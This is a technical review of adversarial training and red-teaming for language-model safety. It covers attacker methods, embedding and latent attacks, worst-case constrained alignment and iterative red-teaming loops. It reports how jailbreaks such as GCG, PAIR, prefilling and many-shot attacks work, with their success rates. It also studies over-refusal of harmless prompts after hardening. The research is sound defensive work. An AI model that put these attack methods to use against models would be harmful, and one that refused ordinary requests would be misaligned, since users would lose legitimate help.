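Prompts can differ in wording and still cover few topics. Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RedTopic*, found that one earlier attacker trained by reinforcement learning wrote mostly about hackers, while another, CALM, repeatedly wrote about assassins. The usual diversity measures did not detect this. Against GPT-4o, CALM's prompts and those from Ding and colleagues' method scored almost the same for variety of wording (0.21 and 0.22), but CALM's scored much lower for variety of topic (0.01 compared with 0.14).

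The method measures topics using embeddings from Llama Guard 3 1B, a safety classifier that has learnt to distinguish kinds of harm. A prompt's topic diversity is 1 minus its average similarity to its nearest neighbours among the successful attacks. The reward combines toxicity and topic diversity in a harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), which stays low if either score is low. The reward also favours answers that stay close to an ordinary starting text, such as a Reddit post, which gives the attacker a realistic setting. Separate rewards discourage gibberish.

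RedTopic succeeded on 23.6% of its attempts against GPT-4o, while CALM succeeded on 82.7%. But RedTopic had a higher yield, defined as success rate multiplied by topic diversity, at 3.2 per hundred attempts compared with 0.9 for CALM. Adding the topic term to another attacker, DiveR-CT, cut its success rate from 79.9% to 48.1% but raised its yield from 1.35 to 2.31. The topic term therefore accounts for a good part of the gain, and the rest probably comes from how RedTopic combines its rewards.

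Ding and colleagues also tested the prompts as training data. They fine-tuned a small assistant based on GPT-2 on a mix of one part adversarial prompts with refusals and two parts ordinary instructions. On two sets of harmful prompts, its refusal rate was on average 25% higher than after the same training with DiveR-CT's prompts. This is direct evidence that topic diversity helps the defender, but the model was very weak by current standards. The higher refusal rate could also come from the model refusing more prompts in general, harmful or not. The test doesn't show how the model would handle attacks aimed at it after training.

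### Attacking embeddings instead of text

A language model first turns each token into a vector. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) attacks those vectors directly, so the attack can follow the gradient in small steps, as attacks on image classifiers do.

Xhonneux and colleagues train on harmful requests x, each with a safe answer and a harmful one. For each request, the attack adds a small vector δ to every token's embedding to make the harmful answer as likely as possible. It takes ten steps of the form

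δ ← δ + α · sign( gradient of log π( harmful | x + δ ) )

where α is the step size. The change to each token has a maximum length of ε, which they set at between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model. With the attack in place, the model's own weights then change to reduce

−log π( safe | x + δ ) + log π( harmful | x + δ ) − log π( y_u | x_u )

The first term makes the safe answer more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third uses ordinary prompts x_u with good answers y_u, because Mazeika and colleagues found that the model could otherwise learn to refuse everything. The second term could decrease without limit as the harmful answer's probability approaches zero, so Xhonneux and colleagues almost switch it off past a threshold, and do the same for the first.

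Their other method, CAPO, needs no ordinary prompts. It works like DPO and compares the trained model with a reference model:

h = log[ π( safe | x + δ ) / π_ref( safe | x ) ] − log[ π( harmful | x + δ ) / π_ref( harmful | x ) ]

Training minimises ( h − 1/(2β) )², which gives h, the preference for the safe answer, a finite target of 1/(2β). The trained model receives the request with the attack, while the reference model receives the clean request because training became unstable otherwise.

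Resistance to embedding attacks carried over to text attacks. CAPO made Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, resist GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on all 40 test requests. The same fine-tuning without attacks did not make Gemma, another small model, more robust. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, though their p-value implies a sample of only four models.

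The phrasing of the training requests can undermine adversarial training. HarmBench requests are mostly blunt commands, and the attack can only vary the requests it starts from. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that both R2D2 and their own models tended to refuse commands and answer polite questions, whether or not the request was harmful. The R2D2 model refused to tell a story when ordered to, but explained how to build a bomb when asked politely.

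### Attacking hidden states

Latent adversarial training, or LAT, applies the same loop deeper in the network. Suppose f is the part of the model that turns a prompt into hidden states (the intermediate vectors inside the network), and g is the part that turns those into an answer. The attack finds

min over δ of L( g( f(x) + δ ), harmful answer )

where L is the loss for producing that answer, and training then teaches the model to give the safe answer with δ still in place. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, change the hidden states at four layers, and only at the positions of the prompt's tokens. They hope that hidden states capture more abstract features than tokens do, so that one change can stand in for many different wordings.

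One experiment compared ordinary refusal training with a version that adds embedding and hidden-state attacks. The results for Llama 3 8B are success rates averaged over three training runs. A prefilling attack writes the start of the model's answer for it, and a many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

| Attack | As released | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
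|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt, an older token search | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The combined method had the lowest attack success rate in every row, but refusal training alone accounted for most of the improvement except under PAIR, where it made the model worse. This is hard to reconcile with the Gemma result and suggests that the benefit of the attacks depends on the model and the loss. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The absolute success rates may be too high, since Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the "successes" were judge errors.

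CAPO and CAT both need much less computation than R2D2, but counts of forward and backward passes overstate the saving. R2D2 used about 166 million passes, compared with 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT, a saving of roughly 300 and 700 times. Sheshadri and colleagues also count over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. Counting passes doesn't account for a GPU's ability to process many candidate suffixes at once. *MixAT* estimates the cost for Zephyr at $192 with R2D2, $20 with CAT and $8 with LAT. The real saving therefore seems to be between 10 and 40 times, which still makes adversarial training affordable for a small research group.

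### What continuous and latent training miss

Most altered embeddings don't correspond to any text. A small change to a request's embeddings also stays close to the original request, while a persuasive rewrite or a fictional scenario may be far from it. Training on altered embeddings therefore doesn't necessarily protect a model against rewrites and fictional scenarios.

*MixAT* measures the gap by counting a harmful request as successful if the model complies with it when asked directly or through any of six attacks. It also reports how often each model answers the harmless requests in XSTest, many of which resemble harmful ones.

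| Training | Zephyr 7B: requests broken | Zephyr 7B: harmless requests answered | Llama 3 8B: requests broken | Llama 3 8B: harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 100% | 98.8% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| CAT | 67.5% | 50.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| LAT | 97.5% | 93.2% | 67.5% | 84.4% |
| PAP prompts alone | 77.5% | 94.0% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 7.5% | 56.4% | 15.0% | 47.6% |

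CAT left most harmful requests breakable and made the models refuse about half of the harmless ones. LAT caused less over-refusal but was hard to tune. Attacks broke 40% of requests on the Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, which made it more robust than the retrained one in the table, but the *MixAT* experiments could not reproduce it from the public code.

MixAT applies embedding attacks to PAP rewrites for half of its training batches and to plain requests for the rest. This moves the search closer to real jailbreaks, and it helped a great deal against attacks that were not in the training data. Making 10% of the examples GCG prompts helped further but raised the cost on Zephyr from about $11 to $80. MixAT also caused severe over-refusal on Llama 3, which went from answering nearly every harmless request to refusing most of them.

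The prompts also had to change as the defender changed. Generating them all before training, on the original model, roughly doubled the share of broken requests, from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. This is one reason some researchers train the attacker alongside the defender.

Results for single attacks are less dependable. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded against Zephyr 40% of the time when the model was trained with R2D2 and 10% when it was trained with CAT. *MixAT* reports the opposite order for the released versions of these models, with 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT. PAIR's results depend on its attacker model and on chance, and 40 requests is a small sample.

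Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, trace part of the problem to the fixed harmful answer in LAT. An attack that always aims for direct compliance exposes the defender to only one kind of failure, while real jailbreaks also produce harmful answers as role play, code and other forms. On Qwen 2.5 7B, LAT cut the average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 100, from 49.9 to 6.9 under GCG, but only from 23.3 to 19.9 under CodeChameleon, the coding-task attack. LAT also raised refusals of harmless borderline prompts from 5.6% to 21.5%.

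Their alternative does not use a target answer. It learns 512 directions in which to push the hidden states at an early layer and records the average shift that each one causes at a later layer. The attack maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix of these shifts. This norm is higher when the shifts are large and point in different directions. For example, two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of about 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are perpendicular.

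With this method, CodeChameleon's score on Qwen fell to 6.3 and the over-refusal rate was 12.5%. That rate may understate over-refusal, because the training data included other prompts from the same benchmark. In another test, the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as all 512, and much better than a single targeted one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the directions' diversity rather than their number. The result shows that most of the 512 were unnecessary, but a fair test of diversity would also need a comparison with 64 similar directions.

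None of these training losses includes a safety constraint, and all the experiments start from ordinary instruction-tuned models. Making the attack set part of a constraint requires a different objective. The choice of attack would still matter, and since developers have full access to their own models, that choice would depend mainly on how much compute each attack needs and how much it covers.

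| Family | Access to the defender | Cost per prompt | Readability | Diversity | Transfer to other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided token search (GCG) | Weights | About 2,600 passes for 5 steps, 257,000 for 500 | Poor | Many strings, one tactic | Unreliable |
| Search by a prompted model (PAIR, TAP) | Answers only | About twenty queries for PAIR | Good | Depends on the attacker model and its instructions | The method works on any model, but each prompt suits one defender |
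| Attackers trained by reinforcement learning | Answers only | One short generation, after a training run of 10,240 attempts in RedTopic | Good if the reward discourages gibberish | Almost none without a reward for it | A trained attacker can succeed against much larger models |
| Changes to embeddings or hidden states | Weights | 10 forward and 10 backward passes in CAT | Not text | Low with a fixed harmful answer | None, since the vectors fit one model |

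## Writing the attacker into the safety constraint

Constrained alignment can meet its limit on harm without exposing the model to any attacks, and adversarial training doesn't require such a limit. The two can be combined by replacing the model's expected cost on a prompt, in the constrained problem, with its expected cost on the most damaging rewording of that prompt. Most of the mathematics carries over, but nobody can be sure of finding the most damaging rewording, and an error in the search changes how strictly training enforces the limit.

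### The worst-case limit

Let A be the set of attacks that the model should withstand, and let a(x) be the prompt that attack a makes out of request x. The combined problem is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

subject to

E_x[ max over a in A of E_{y∼π(·|a(x))}[ c(x, y) ] ] ≤ τ

The inner expectation is the average cost of the model's answers to one attacked prompt. The maximum selects the attack that gives the highest average cost for that request, and the outer expectation averages over requests. If A includes leaving the request unchanged, a model that meets this limit also meets the ordinary limit on the same requests.

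The model answers a(x), but the cost model scores the answer against the original request x. A disguise that fools the language model might also fool the cost model, so it helps to keep the disguise out of the cost model's input. Scoring against x also means that the attacker gains nothing by switching to a different harmful topic. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) offers loosely related evidence from a model that reads images as well as text. A judge that saw only the text of the request and the answer agreed with a human annotator more closely (a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement) than a judge that also saw the image (0.71). If an attack gets the model to answer in code, scoring the answer would still require a judge that can decode it.

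The outer average should cover only harmful requests, so that safe answers to ordinary questions can't offset successful attacks. The reward and the KL penalty need to cover both attacked and ordinary prompts. Otherwise the ideal model could refuse every attacked prompt without lowering its reward or raising its KL penalty, and the calculation would not measure how much hardening worsens either one.

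The Lagrangian now depends on the attacks as well as on λ:

L(π, λ, a) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) − λ · ( E_x[ expected cost on a(x) ] − τ )

Training maximizes L over the model and minimizes it over λ and the attacker. The multiplier λ sets the weight of the penalty for harm, and the attacker chooses the prompts on which that penalty is computed, so the attacker has no effect on L when λ = 0.

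### Why duality survives on paper

For a fixed attack, the expected cost is linear in the model's probabilities, so a system that uses model 1 for half its answers and model 2 for the rest has an expected cost halfway between theirs. The worst-case cost is the maximum of these linear functions over all attacks, which is convex but generally not linear. Mixing two models can therefore lower the worst case, but can't raise it above the average of their separate worst cases. Suppose model 1 costs +1 under attack A and −1 under attack B, and model 2 does the reverse. Each has a worst case of +1, but an even mix costs 0 under both attacks, so its worst case is 0.

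The objective is concave because the reward is linear and the KL penalty is convex. Huang and colleagues use this to show strong duality for any finite number of average limits, and the standard theorem for convex problems extends to the worst-case limit. This extension requires that the attacker find the maximum and that some model satisfy the limit by some margin under every attack.

The worked example can serve as a check. On the jailbreak, the reference model's odds of a full answer are 19 to 1, and the best objective value without a limit is 1.96. With the limit at −0.5, the dual function reaches its minimum of −1.20 at λ = 3.02. The constrained model gives the full answer a quarter of the time, for an average reward of 0.50 and a KL penalty of 1.70, so its objective value is also −1.20. On the undisguised request, the same limit only lowered the value from 1.43 to 0.37. The value falls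 much further on the jailbreak, largely because the model has to move a long way from a reference model that nearly always complies.

### What real networks lose

The argument depends on being able to mix models freely. Averaging the weights of two real networks doesn't average their behaviour, so the problem is no longer convex.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, estimate how much this matters for image classifiers. Under their assumptions, the value that training computes differs from the true optimum by at most

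M · α + (1 + ν) · max( ζ_R, ζ_N )

with high probability. Here α measures how closely a single network can reproduce a mix of two others, and M is the rate at which the loss can change with the network's output. ζ_R and ζ_N are the errors from estimating the attacked and unattacked losses on a finite sample, and ν is (roughly) the size of the multiplier. A flexible network and plenty of data make the gap small, but a constraint that is hard to satisfy has a large multiplier and therefore a looser bound.

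The bound is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't automatically apply to language models. It assumes that the sampling errors shrink for every possible network at once, which is harder to establish for attacked inputs than for ordinary ones. It also guarantees only that one of the best solutions at the final multiplier will nearly satisfy the constraint, and training might reach a different one. Alternating updates may also fail to converge, as they can under an ordinary constraint, and the attacker adds a third component that changes during training.

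### The training loop

In outline, with D for the ordinary prompts and H for a set of harmful requests, the method is:

```
start with π = π_ref, λ = 1 and an attacker
repeat:
    draw ordinary prompts from D and harmful requests x from H
    for each harmful request x:
        run the attacker on the current π to get rewordings a_1(x), ..., a_m(x)
        sample n answers to each rewording and average c(x, y)
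        keep the rewording a*(x) with the highest average
        sample n new answers to a*(x) and average their costs to get C(x)
    update π by reinforcement learning:
        on ordinary prompts, raise r
        on attacked prompts a*(x), raise r − λ · c, scored against x
        apply the KL penalty to both
    λ ← max( 0, λ + α · ( average of C(x) − τ ) )
until the average of C(x) stays near or below τ and λ stops changing
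```

The search for attacks takes most of the computation. With 64 harmful requests, 20 rewordings of each and four answers per rewording, the model writes 5,120 answers before each update. A developer could reuse attacks for several updates, but they become less effective as the model adapts.

Without the second sample of answers, the loop would overstate the cost. Suppose the attacker proposes eight rewordings, the model gives a full answer to each of them a quarter of the time, and the developer samples four answers per rewording. Every rewording has a true expected cost of −0.5, but the highest of the eight measured averages will average about +0.14, because the developer has picked the sample that happened to contain the most full answers.

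The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm can also cancel the multiplier's effect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In Han's set-up, the reward on a harmful prompt is 1 − (1 + λ) · p, where p is the judge's probability that the answer is harmful. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor 1 + λ. In three runs with this fault, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the model didn't get any safer. It gave harmful answers to 10.2% of the test prompts, compared with 8.9% for a model trained without a limit. Han avoids the problem by leaving out the division, or by standardising the reward and the cost separately before weighting them. If the reward also included helpfulness, as in the loop above, λ would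 still shift the balance between helpfulness and safety even with the division, but it would not change the overall strength of the signal.

Another weakness of GRPO is that a group gives no training signal if all its answers get the same score. Han therefore kept only the 130 of 598 harmful prompts on which four sampled answers did not all get the same score. In the worked example, the constrained model gives a full answer to the jailbreak 86% of the time, so about 56% of groups of four would contain only full answers. The most successful attacks would therefore often give no training signal. Groups of 16 would reduce that share to about 10%, and supervised training on refusals would avoid the problem.

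### A weak attacker relaxes the limit

Suppose the attacker in the worked example never finds the jailbreak that multiplies the reference odds by 19, and the best it finds is a rewording that multiplies them by 3. Training then raises λ to 2.10, where the model fully answers that rewording 25% of the time and the measured worst-case expected cost is exactly −0.5. The model still fully answers the stronger jailbreak 68% of the time, at an expected cost of +0.36.

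Han proves a rule that describes this error, though for inaccurate judges rather than weak attackers. Let b be the measured cost minus the true cost. If training settles with λ somewhere between zero and its maximum, the true cost settles at τ − b instead of τ. In the example, b is −0.86, so training enforces a limit of +0.36 on the true cost. If b is negative enough, the measured cost is below the limit from the start, λ drops to zero, and the constraint does nothing. If b is large and positive, λ rises to its maximum, and that maximum determines the model's behaviour. Han tested the rule by distorting a judge's scores without changing their order. In every run, each of the three outcomes occurred where the rule predicted it.

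Differences of this size between attackers are common. Mia and colleagues' nine attacks on one Llama model had success rates from 0% to 76%, so a loop that used only the weakest would have produced no failures to correct. A safety margin doesn't solve this. The pessimistic limit in HC-RLHF, from Chittepu and colleagues, allows for noise in the sampled costs, but the samples contain no information about attacks the attacker never found.

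### Attacked prompts in one average

The easiest way to approximate the worst-case problem is to add attacked prompts to D and keep a single limit on the average. If attacked prompts make up 1% of D, the worked example barely changes. If they make up half, λ rises to 2.56, and the model still gives a full answer to the jailbreak 46% of the time. It gives a full answer to the undisguised request only 4% of the time, which offsets the jailbreak answers and brings the average down to −0.5.

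λ must reach 3.02 to bring the jailbreak itself within the limit. With a single average, that weight applies to every prompt, which makes the model less likely to help with harmless requests. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The helpful answer has a reward of 2, but the cost model wrongly gives it a cost of −0.2 because it mentions toxic gas. A refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1, and the reference model is equally likely to give either response. The odds of a helpful answer are then e^(2 − 0.8λ) to 1. The model helps 88% of the time with no penalty, 68% at λ = 1.55, and 40% at λ = 3.02.

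The over-refusal comes from the scoring error as much as from λ. If the cost model had given the helpful answer the refusal's cost of −1, λ would not have affected the choice between them. A developer who can't raise λ without causing refusals may therefore benefit more from correcting the cost model on borderline requests than from adding a new constraint.

### A separate limit for each attack family

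A developer can instead write one limit for ordinary prompts and one for each family of attacks, such as optimised suffixes, role play and persuasive rewrites:

E_x[ expected cost on a_j(x) ] ≤ τ_j for each family j

Each limit has its own multiplier λ_j, which rises only while the model exceeds that limit. In the worked example, the jailbreak family gets a weight of 3.02 and ordinary prompts keep a weight of 1.55, so the model still answers the question about cleaning products 68% of the time.

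Huang and colleagues' method of solving for the multiplier before training extends directly to this design, with one multiplier to solve for per limit. It would work for fixed prompts, such as a collection of hand-written jailbreaks, but not for an attacker that adapts to the model as it trains, because that attacker's prompts don't exist before training.

Limiting the average cost of each attack family separately is weaker than limiting the worst-case average. Suppose there are two requests, and family A succeeds only on the first while family B succeeds only on the second. If each success has a cost of +1 and each failure a cost of −1, both families have an average cost of 0. But an attacker who can choose the family for each request succeeds on both, so the worst-case average is +1.

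The theory also assumes that the model can treat an attacked prompt and a borderline harmless one as unrelated. A real network uses the same weights for both, so training it to refuse one may make it refuse the other. Training with MixAT made Llama 3 refuse most of the harmless requests in XSTest, though MixAT set no limit on such refusals.

Han's main experiment seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing separate limits. It used Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that takes both images and text. One limit capped the rate of harmful help at 10% on 120 harmful prompts, and another capped the rate of refusals at 10% on 200 harmless prompts. Each limit had its own multiplier. The test set contained 1,037 adversarial prompts absent from the training data, including some that hide the harmful request in an image.

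| Training (average of three runs) | Harmful answers to adversarial prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| With limits, using the judge's raw scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| With limits, using corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The judge's raw scores overestimated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so the refusal multiplier kept climbing even though the model hardly ever refused a harmless prompt. The rising multiplier worked against the limit on harm. To correct the scores, Han had a stronger model label a sample of training answers and fitted a curve that maps the judge's scores to those labels.

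This small intervention cut harmful answers from 28.9% to 12.8% on HADES, a benchmark of attacks with optimised images that was not used in training. Refusals of harmless prompts rose but stayed well within their limit. However, all the training prompts came from fixed benchmarks, and no attacker looked for new ones as the model changed. The limits also held only approximately on new prompts. When Han set the limit on harm to 5%, the rate on the test set was 6.5%.

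### A limit for every prompt and attack

The strictest design removes the averaging over requests and requires

expected cost on a(x) ≤ τ for every x in H and every a in A

This would need a multiplier for every combination of request and attack. Robey and colleagues show how to handle them. They start from ordinary adversarial training, replace the worst-case loss for each image x with a variable t(x), and add the constraint that no allowed change to x may cause a loss above t(x). The problem is called "semi-infinite" because it has finitely many variables to optimise but infinitely many constraints for each image. For each image, the multipliers on these constraints are non-negative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over attacks.

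The same step works for the limit on E_x[ max … ]. For each request, the weights on the different attacks add up to λ, so the attacker is a distribution over attacks rather than a single best attack. If each request has its own limit, the total weight can also differ between requests, and training puts more weight on requests that are hard to defend.

Robey and colleagues also derive the shape of a suitable distribution. It gives each change δ a weight proportional to

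max( loss(δ) − μ, 0 )

where μ is a threshold. Changes that cause a loss below μ get no weight, and the rest count in proportion to the excess. For a language model, a developer could apply the formula to a pool of attacks. If three attacks have expected costs of 0.7, 0.1 and −0.6, and μ is −0.1, they get weights of 80%, 20% and 0%. This may be more stable than always training on the single worst attack, since the model could learn to resist A while getting worse at B, then the reverse, and so on without end. The derivation assumes changes that vary continuously, however, which is true of embeddings but not of wordings.

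In their experiments, Robey and colleagues sampled changes in proportion to the loss, which is simpler than using the threshold. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, one version of their method classified 85.0% of unaltered pictures and 50.1% of attacked ones correctly. The figures for standard adversarial training were 83.8% and 48.1%. When they fixed the multiplier at various values instead of adjusting it, accuracy under attack ranged from 45.7% to 49.5%. The gains are modest, and they tried no fixed value above 1.

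Their constrained problem minimises the worst-case loss and puts the limit on ordinary performance, which is the reverse of constrained alignment. A developer could do the same by setting a minimum level of helpfulness on ordinary prompts and then reducing the worst-case cost as far as possible. This might be more practical for language models, because the current model's helpfulness is easy to measure, while nobody knows in advance what worst-case limit a given network can meet.

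Developers also need to take some care in choosing which prompts a strict limit covers. If the limit of −0.5 applied to the question about cleaning products, the model could give the helpful answer at most 62.5% of the time, because that answer's cost of −0.2 is above the limit. The table compares the designs in the worked example, assuming an ideal model and an attacker that finds the jailbreak.

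| Design | Weight on cost | Full answer to the jailbreak | Full answer to the undisguised request | Help with the harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary limit, no attacks | 1.55 | 86% | 25% | 68% |
| One average, 1% attacked | 1.57 | 86% | 24% | 68% |
| One average, half attacked | 2.56 | 46% | 4% | 49% |
| One weight, high enough for the jailbreak | 3.02 | 25% | 2% | 40% |
| Separate limits | 3.02 for the jailbreak, 1.55 elsewhere | 25% | 25% | 68% |
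| The same limit for every prompt, harmless ones included | Different for each prompt | 25% | 25% | 62.5% |

A 25% rate is far too high for real jailbreaks, so a developer would set a much lower limit for attacked prompts. The lower limit would widen the difference between using a single weight and using separate weights.

### Limiting the share of broken requests

Attack success rates count the requests that an attacker breaks, and none of these designs limits that number directly. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use a constraint of the right form for a different problem, which is keeping a model safe while it learns from data that includes harmful examples. They require that no more than a small share of safety examples get worse by more than a set amount. Applied to attacks, the constraint would be

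P_x( worst-case expected cost on x > τ ) ≤ s

where s is the share of requests that an attacker may break.

A yes-or-no count has no useful gradient, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a function that is never smaller than the count. For an example that exceeds its threshold by z, the function is max(1 + κz, 0), where κ (β in their paper) sets the steepness. With their setting of κ = 10, an example exactly at the threshold counts as a full violation, and one that is 0.1 or more below it counts as zero. Using this function instead of the raw count also makes the constraint convex again in the model's probabilities, so the duality argument would still apply. The function is stricter than the count, and an example that the attacker pushes far above its threshold counts as many violations instead of one.

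At each step, they make the smallest change to the ordinary training gradient that keeps the constraint satisfied, instead of using a multiplier that rises and falls over many updates. They report better results than existing defences on three models and three tasks, but the attack they consider is harmful training data, not hostile prompts.

### What researchers have tried

No published experiment seems to have trained a language model under a worst-case limit on expected cost while an attacker searched for new prompts, though one could easily have gone unnoticed. The full loop and the separate limits for attack families appear to exist only as formulations. A few other papers come close to them in different ways.

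Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, train a model against the worst objective in a set. They prove that constrained reinforcement learning is a special case, in which each possible value of the Lagrange multiplier gives one objective in the set. A distribution over a fixed pool of attacks would fit the same framework, because the weights on the attacks are additional multipliers. In their one test on a language model, the multiplier is the only adversary. They fine-tuned Pythia-70m (70 million parameters) using a reward model and a cost model from the Safe RLHF project, and the objective fell steadily and then levelled off. They didn't attack the model or report how often it gave harmful answers. Their convergence theorem for this algorithm doesn't strictly apply to the test, because it requires strong concavity in the multiplier and the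 Lagrangian is only linear in it.

In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) learn the constraints themselves from examples of good and bad behaviour. They treat adversarial text as one of several "domains" the model may encounter, alongside clean text and text with spelling mistakes, and propose training on a mix of domains with a limit on the worst outcomes (CVaR). An attacker who searches for the weakest point is harder to defend against than a domain with a fixed probability. They report fewer violations when the danger zones moved in a text-based navigation game, and no violations after they applied the learned constraints to a small version of BERT, an older language model. Neither result is much evidence about jailbreaks of a chat model.

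*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) also describes its game between an attacker and a defender as constrained, but its constraints restrict which policies the players may use. For example, the attacker must follow a set format and remain able to write harmless prompts. The game has no limit on expected cost and no multiplier to enforce one.

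## Red-teaming in rounds after alignment

The simplest way to combine attacks with constrained training is to alternate them. Developers align a model, freeze it, attack it, label the harmful answers, train again on what they found, and repeat. This is much easier to run than training an attacker and a defender together, and people can inspect each batch of failures before the model learns from it. The drawback is that each round trains the model against attacks on its previous version.

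### Safe RLHF's three rounds

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues already had researchers attack the current model by hand before the second and third rounds. They then added prompts that exposed weaknesses the original data didn't cover. The prompts for each round came from four sources.

| Type of prompt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to safety | 1,448 | 1,480 | 1,501 |
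| Safety-related, already solved | 379 | 1,449 | 2,471 |
| Safety-related, not yet solved | 3,491 | 1,500 | 942 |
| From red-teaming | 0 | 464 | 636 |

Red-team prompts made up about 9% of the second round and 11% of the third. The first round lowered the harmfulness scores (costs) of the model's answers, and the second further reduced the number of harmful answers. The third mainly made answers more helpful while keeping most of them harmless. Dai and colleagues give exact harm rates only for the starting and final models, and they credit red-teaming with helping to make the models less harmful.

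That may be true, but the design can't separate the effect of red-teaming from the other changes. The labels, score models, ordinary prompts and cost limit also changed, and the weight on a term that preserves the model's earlier instruction-following fell from 8 to 2 and then to 1. A fair test would train the second-round model twice with identical settings, once with the 464 red-team prompts and once with 464 other safety prompts.

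The final harm rate is also weak evidence of how well Beaver-v3 resists new attacks. The evaluation set included a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, but those phases targeted Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2 and ended before Beaver-v3 existed.

A single average limit also does little to prevent harmful answers to red-team prompts at these proportions. If the jailbreak from the worked example made up 11% of the prompts, λ would rise only to 1.75, and the ideal model would still fully answer the jailbreak 81% of the time. This isn't an estimate of how Beaver-v3 behaves, because Beaver-v3 had a stricter limit and a real network may generalise from the attacks in its training data.

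### MART automates the loop

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human attackers with a language model. The attacker and defender both started from LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, after ordinary instruction tuning. Ge and colleagues wrote about 2,400 seed prompts, 1,700 for training and 700 for evaluation. The attacker learned from the training prompts to read one hostile prompt and write another with the same topic and style.

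In each round, the attacker writes variations on the prompts that succeeded in the previous round. The defender answers them, and a safety reward model scores the answers. The attacker then trains on pairs of prompts, each an old prompt and a new one that worked.

The defender trains on its own best answers, which must score above a threshold for both safety and helpfulness. A curt refusal usually fails the helpfulness test, which should limit over-refusal. But in most rounds the defender writes only one answer per prompt, so a prompt that breaks it leaves no safe answer to learn from. The attacker trains on the successful attack, while the defender trains on similar prompts that it already handled well. The first and last rounds are partial exceptions. In the first, the defender writes extra answers with a safety instruction in front of the prompt, and in the last it writes several answers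 to each prompt.

Four rounds reduced the rate of unsafe answers by up to 84.7% on hostile prompts, and helpfulness on ordinary prompts stayed about the same. But by the last round, the defender had largely converged on the generated prompts and safety had almost stopped improving. Since the attacker only learned to write variations on earlier prompts, this convergence is weak evidence of resistance to other kinds of attack. *MTSA* (2025), which applies red-teaming in rounds to multi-turn conversations, uses MART as a baseline.

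### Repairing the scorer before the model

MART relies on its reward models to detect harm. If the safety model scores a harmful answer as safe, the loop records a failed attack and may add the answer to the defender's training data. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues) addresses this by attacking the defender and its reward model at the same time.

The defender is Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and the reward model has 4 billion parameters. The attacker is an 8-billion-parameter model altered so that it rarely refuses. It builds each prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a persuasive tactic, then writes one harmful answer and one safe answer to the prompt. The defender also answers the prompt, and a judge rates that answer from 0 (safe) to 5. The reward model scores the attacker's two answers.

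The result determines which model needs more training. If the defender answers safely but the reward model gives the harmful text a high score, the example goes into the reward model's training data. If the defender answers harmfully and the reward model gives harmful text a low score, the prompt goes into the defender's training data. If both fail, the example goes into both sets.

After a warm-up with uniform sampling, the attacker favours the components that have worked. Each successful attack changes the weight w of a component to

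min( w · (1 + 0.2 · judge score / 5 + 0.2 · min(reward / 40, 1)), 0.15 )

One success can therefore raise a weight by at most 40%, and the rise is larger if the reward model also gives harmful text a high score. The cap of 0.15 keeps the attacker from settling on a single component. With uniform sampling throughout, the repaired model gave unsafe answers to 12% of HarmBench requests, compared with 5% for adaptive sampling.

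Liang and colleagues then fine-tune the reward model before using it to train the defender with reinforcement learning. The order matters because if the reward model gives high scores to harmful answers to a new attack, reinforcement learning on that attack trains the defender to produce them.

ARES has no cost limit, but the problem would be worse with one. If the cost model gives a full answer to the worked example's jailbreak the same cost as a refusal, λ has no effect on the choice between them, and the ideal model gives the full answer 99% of the time. Because the cost model scores these answers as safe, they also lower the average measured cost. If the jailbreak makes up 11% of the prompts, λ falls from 1.55 to 1.47, and full answers to the undisguised request rise from 25% to 28%. Adding attacks before repairing the cost model would therefore loosen the limit on other prompts. Pandit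 and colleagues trained CS-RLHF's cost model on data that included harmful answers to jailbreaks, but they didn't update it in rounds.

The table gives the share of answers that the judge did not rate as completely safe, along with refusals of harmless requests in XSTest. StrongReject is another set of harmful requests.

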